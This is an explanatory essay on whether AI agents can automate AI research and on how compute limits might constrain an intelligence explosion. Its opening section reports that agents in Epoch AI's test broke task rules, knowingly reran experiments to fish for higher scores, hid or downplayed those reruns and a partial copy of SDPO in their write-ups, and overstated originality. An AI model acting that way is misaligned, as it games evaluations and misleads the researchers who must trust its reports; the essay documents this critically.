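Autoresearch starts from a working program and looks for small improvements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a new way of training a language model after its main training stage and beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

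On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it slowed training considerably and seems to have copied earlier methods that Sol had access to. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical runs so that random variation would give them a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both agents also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to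 check all of the agents' research carefully, which reduces the time the agents save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, so their results don't measure the ability to invent the method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several poor runs. No model matched the original result, even when given the paper's text, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

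This was only one task, and the standard was high because SDPO is a published human success. A typical research project might also fail to match it with 3,000 GPU-hours. A comparison with a group of people working under the same conditions would have been fairer. The misleading write-ups are a problem regardless of the standard.

### Research without a score to improve

In Epoch's task, agents can still measure their progress by a benchmark score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that such evaluations cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the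 results and rejected both.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred work that resembled their own, though they also knew the questions better than almost anyone. Together with Epoch's test, the result suggests that agents are better at building and running experiments than at deciding which experiments would answer a question.

So far, agents have shown they can run many versions of a working training program in parallel when a quick test scores each version. Laboratories could probably divide the engineering between agents too, because separate projects seldom need to wait for one another. Agents did the engineering unaided for Kirgis and colleagues. In Li's system, language models attempted 64 repairs to crashed runs, and 52 worked the first time.

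None of these tests shows whether running many agents at once would speed up the less routine parts of research, such as choosing a question, abandoning a failing approach or recognising that a result is new. Neither Epoch nor Kirgis and colleagues measured how the chance of success changes with the number of agents. If one agent had a 5% chance of inventing something as good as SDPO, 59 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as for random search. Those attempts would use 177,000 GPU-hours. Copies of one model would probably share many ideas, which would lower the chance of success. Someone would also have to find the real success among dozens of write-ups that claim one.

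## How far small experiments relieve the compute limit on AI research

If AI agents become as good as human researchers, a laboratory could run thousands of them at once. They would still need processors for their experiments, and a laboratory can't copy processors the way it copies software. How much this limit would hold back AI research depends largely on how much the agents could learn from small runs.

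### The argument step by step

The debate is mostly about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without any new hardware. The argument that compute would prevent it has four premises:

1. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, laboratories will have far more research labour than they have now.
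2. Research needs experiments as well as labour, because nobody can reliably work out on paper which ideas will improve a model.
3. Experiments need compute, and the supply of compute is fixed in the short run.
4. Extra labour can't make up for the missing compute.

If all four hold, progress speeds up only until the laboratory is using its compute about as well as it can. It then slows again, because ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes more experiments.

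The first premise needs qualifying because AI systems that do research also use compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs these systems and leaves experiments to future research. But in SkyPilot's session with 16 GPUs, the language model accounted for only about 3% of the cost, so labour was by far the cheaper input.

The third premise holds only for a matter of months. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Forethought nevertheless holds experiment compute constant in its simulations to isolate the effect of software. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

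### An equation for research progress

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn the argument into an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* the compute for research, *L* the research labour and θ a constant. *F* combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes how hard new ideas are to find. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

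The exponent λ sets the penalty for parallel work. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives only ten times the progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research has such a penalty and manufacturing need not. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

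The formula for research effort is

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the other. The table shows research effort when labour grows but compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

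| Labour compared with today | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Whether progress accelerates without bound depends on all these values. The last column of the next table gives an example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

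| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, so no explosion |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so an explosion |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

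### Counting experiments instead of compute

The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the largest models. But if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of a frontier run, a training run at the scale of the largest models of the day, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try a version in which the number of experiments replaces compute:

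*E* = *x* × *K*_research / *K*_training.

*K*_training is the compute for training frontier models. The factor *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Suppose a laboratory's research compute is a third of what a frontier run needs. If only full-size experiments are informative, *x* = 1 and the laboratory has a third of the compute it needs for one experiment. If results at a thousandth of the scale carry over, *x* = 1,000 and it can run about 333 experiments.

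A constant *x* doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, even though this looks like a large relief. If σ is below 1, progress still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is a thousand times higher with 333 experiments than with a third of an experiment. Labour would have to grow much more before the shortage of experiments limited progress. A high *x* can therefore allow a long period of fast progress, even if it can't make the acceleration permanent.

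The result could change if AI systems got better at extrapolating as they improved. Suppose *x* grows in proportion to *A*^*s*, while AI labour grows in proportion to *A*. When the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one sets the pace, so for *s* below 1 the condition becomes

φ + *s*λ > 1.

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, *s* must be above about 0.71, which means each tenfold improvement in algorithms would have to let researchers learn the same from experiments about five times smaller. That couldn't continue forever, because the models would eventually be too small to show the effect under study, but it might continue for long enough to matter.

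The small-scale research described earlier suggests that *x* varies greatly between questions. In the GPT-3 experiment with μTransfer, one of the shorter proxy runs took about 1/12,500 of the target's compute, but the whole search took 7%, so *x* was only about 15. In *DataDecide*, a run with 2% of the target's compute gave an *x* of about 50 but chose the wrong dataset in a fifth of pairs. For a problem that appears only in very large models, *x* is close to 1.

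All of these targets were far smaller than today's largest models. The figures also come from human researchers, so they don't show whether AI systems would extrapolate better.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible should use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. In the model, this gives

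ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ ln(*w*/*p*),

where *H* is the number of employees, *w* the wage and *p* the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour, a company with σ = 2.58 uses about six times as much of it per employee. A company with σ = 0 doesn't change the ratio at all.

They fitted the equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For raw compute, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. For frontier experiments, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

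The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the input is compute, that share rose as the price fell, as one would expect with substitutes, but if the input is frontier experiments, companies were spending more to keep up the supply as the price rose, as one would expect with complements.

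Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and assumptions:

| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But 0.89 is slightly below the dividing line of 1, so the evidence that raw compute and labour are substitutes depends on how one measures the price of compute.

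The data are weak. The employee counts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The compute figures cover only notable models and miss most of what companies used. This method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The undercount could bias the estimates, but only if it changed over time.

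The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. So in their data, every company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The −0.10 estimate reflects only how employee numbers varied with prices at a given level of training compute. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real number of experiments changed a lot.

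### How much compute goes to experiments

Later figures suggest that experiments receive a much larger share than one third of training compute. The 2024 report listed OpenAI's spending as $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI had spread over several years, and actual research spending was about $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models would have cost only about $500 million of that.

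*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.4 |

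Whitfill and Wu's assumption corresponds to 33 cents in the last column. With OpenAI's ratio and *x* = 1,000, the laboratory in the earlier example could run about 9,400 experiments instead of 333. The true number would be lower, because the other spending also covers synthetic data and models the company never released, and because GPUs tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

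Like a constant *x*, a constant ratio doesn't change σ or the conditions for an explosion, however high it is. But the ratio has probably changed over time, which does affect the estimate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's total compute kept growing while its training runs stopped growing at their usual rate, with GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. That left more compute for experiments relative to the size of a frontier run.

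Companies could also move compute from serving customers to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers. Moving all of that compute to R&D would increase R&D compute by less than half.

### The case that the limit binds late

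Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, authors at Epoch AI had taken σ to be 0.7, the elasticity between labour and capital that one study found in American manufacturing. At that value, they argued, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, at that value and with equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Elasticity estimates from other parts of the economy put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

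Forethought estimates how much abundant labour could speed up AI research without more compute. It considers a ceiling below 10-fold implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. It lists ways to get more from the same compute, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping them early and making every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so figures from manufacturing may overstate how much compute limits AI research.

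Some of these savings are easy to put into the equation. If better methods give researchers the same information for a tenth of the compute, the effect is the same as having ten times the compute, and a ceiling of 5.7 rises to 57. Savings of that size have occurred, for example in the main Hyperband tests. But laboratories already use early stopping and small models, so AI researchers would have to improve on those methods rather than introduce them.

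Forethought also objects that the argument extrapolates too far. In economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker limits, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, which AI researchers might do in days.

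Another objection is that the estimates count workers without considering how good they are. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't show how much extra compute the better employees would want.

The disagreement over frontier-scale experiments is harder to settle. More efficient algorithms let a laboratory train a model of a given ability with less compute, so it can run more experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply that this doesn't increase the number of frontier experiments, because the same algorithms make the frontier run more powerful. Forethought answers that such experiments may be unnecessary. It adds that their number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster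 than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress didn't slow. This history is suggestive, but the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0. The choice of ρ therefore matters sooner than Forethought expects, which is only after labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

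### The case that the limit binds early

Limited compute can prevent an intelligence explosion even if it never caps progress. Economists measure returns to research with a number, *r*, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in Whitfill and Wu's notation. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies software quality by 2^*r*, so if labour is the only input, an explosion requires *r* above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, which would be high enough for an explosion under that condition.

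However, those estimates assume that all of the research effort can grow. If σ = 1 and compute is fixed, only the labour part of the effort can grow, and the condition becomes (1 − γ)*r* > 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending and use that share as an estimate of γ. This cuts the returns to between 0.4 and 0.63, too low for an explosion. Forethought also considers σ = 1 but thinks the returns are comfortably high enough. With Ho and Whitfill's compute share, *r* would have to be above 3 for that to be true.

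These estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, are very uncertain. One method measures effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that language-model researchers took from other fields. Another uses OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out work by universities and other companies. If effort outside OpenAI grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true returns would be higher than this method suggests.

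The evidence on frontier experiments is also mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from limited data that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, but says nobody knows whether they must. Epoch AI argues that inventions whose benefit grows with scale make the compute limit more serious, because researchers may need large runs to find them.

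### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little and propose three kinds of experiment. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they achieve. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, labour could evidently replace much of the compute. AI agents would be convenient subjects, because a laboratory can start many identical copies with different budgets. Epoch AI's test gave every agent the same budget, so it doesn't measure how well labour replaces compute.

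Ho and Whitfill would also test how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones, effectively measuring *x*. Several studies of scaling laws and training data already do this for particular questions, at sizes well below the frontier. The third experiment would separate improvements in data from improvements in algorithms. If most progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.

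Testing at the frontier requires the compute for a frontier run, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill also warn that good measurements wouldn't fix a badly chosen model. All the estimates come from a period when research inputs grew steadily, whereas in an explosion they would grow much faster.

### Why faster researchers still have to wait

Even unlimited compute wouldn't remove the time that experiments take. If each experiment in a chain needs the result of the one before, the whole chain takes at least

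*T* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ,

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the lengths of the experiments. A laboratory can run any number of configurations side by side at each step, but that doesn't shorten the chain. Whitfill and Wu's equation has no such limit. If σ is at least 1, it predicts that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, before a single experiment could finish.

Suppose a project needs 20 one-day rounds of small runs, three ten-day rounds of medium runs, and a final round with a single 100-day run. After each of these 24 rounds, people take three days to study the results and prepare what comes next. The 100-day figure is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took between 90 and 165 days.

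| Plan | Small runs | Medium runs | Final run | Work after each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 20 days | 30 days | 100 days | 72 days | 222 days |
| AI researchers who work instantly | 20 days | 30 days | 100 days | 0 | 150 days |
| The same, without medium runs | 20 days | 0 | 100 days | 0 | 120 days |
| The same, with small runs only | 20 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 days |

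Infinitely fast researchers would finish only about 1.5 times as quickly as people if they had to run the same experiments, but 11 times as quickly if small runs could answer the whole question. Extrapolating well from small runs therefore saves elapsed time as well as compute. If someone needs the large model itself, though, training it still takes 100 days.

The choice between more runs and faster runs also affects how long a chain can be. Take the laboratory that can do 333 small experiments in the time of a frontier run, again 100 days. If runs split perfectly over processors, it has choices such as these:

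| Experiments at once | Length of each | Rounds in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 | 3 days | 33 |
| 1 | 7 hours | 333 |

All three plans use the same compute. In practice, small models don't split well over a large cluster, so the laboratory couldn't get all the way to seven hours.

### How the AI Futures Project models these limits

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes several of these limits in its simulations of AI progress. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. The model applies a parallel-work penalty of about λ = 0.5 to coding labour, so 100 times as many coders count as ten times the labour. It treats labour and compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of −0.155. The group is very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research,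 with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

Automating coding therefore helps less and less in the model as compute runs short. Most of the further acceleration comes from what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, so better taste speeds up research even when compute is fixed. Progress keeps accelerating if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The chance of this is 38% with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the authors.

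This makes taste the main way around the compute limit in the model, and there is little direct evidence of how fast taste will improve. In tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, agents were worse at judging ideas than at carrying them out. But companies in the model can't shift towards research that needs less compute, which is partly why Lifland expects faster progress than the model predicts.

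In August 2026 the group added a limit on elapsed time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a company has to train a new model before many software improvements can make its AI researchers better. When they simulated that training run, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

Recent progress has nevertheless been faster than the model predicted. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow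 down.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3. It's also weak evidence about the compute limit, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly over the same period and a factor of 1.7 is below even the lowest ceiling of 2 that Forethought derives from economic studies. If a laboratory progressed ten times as fast with the same compute, that would rule out many of those ceilings, including the one of about six from manufacturing.
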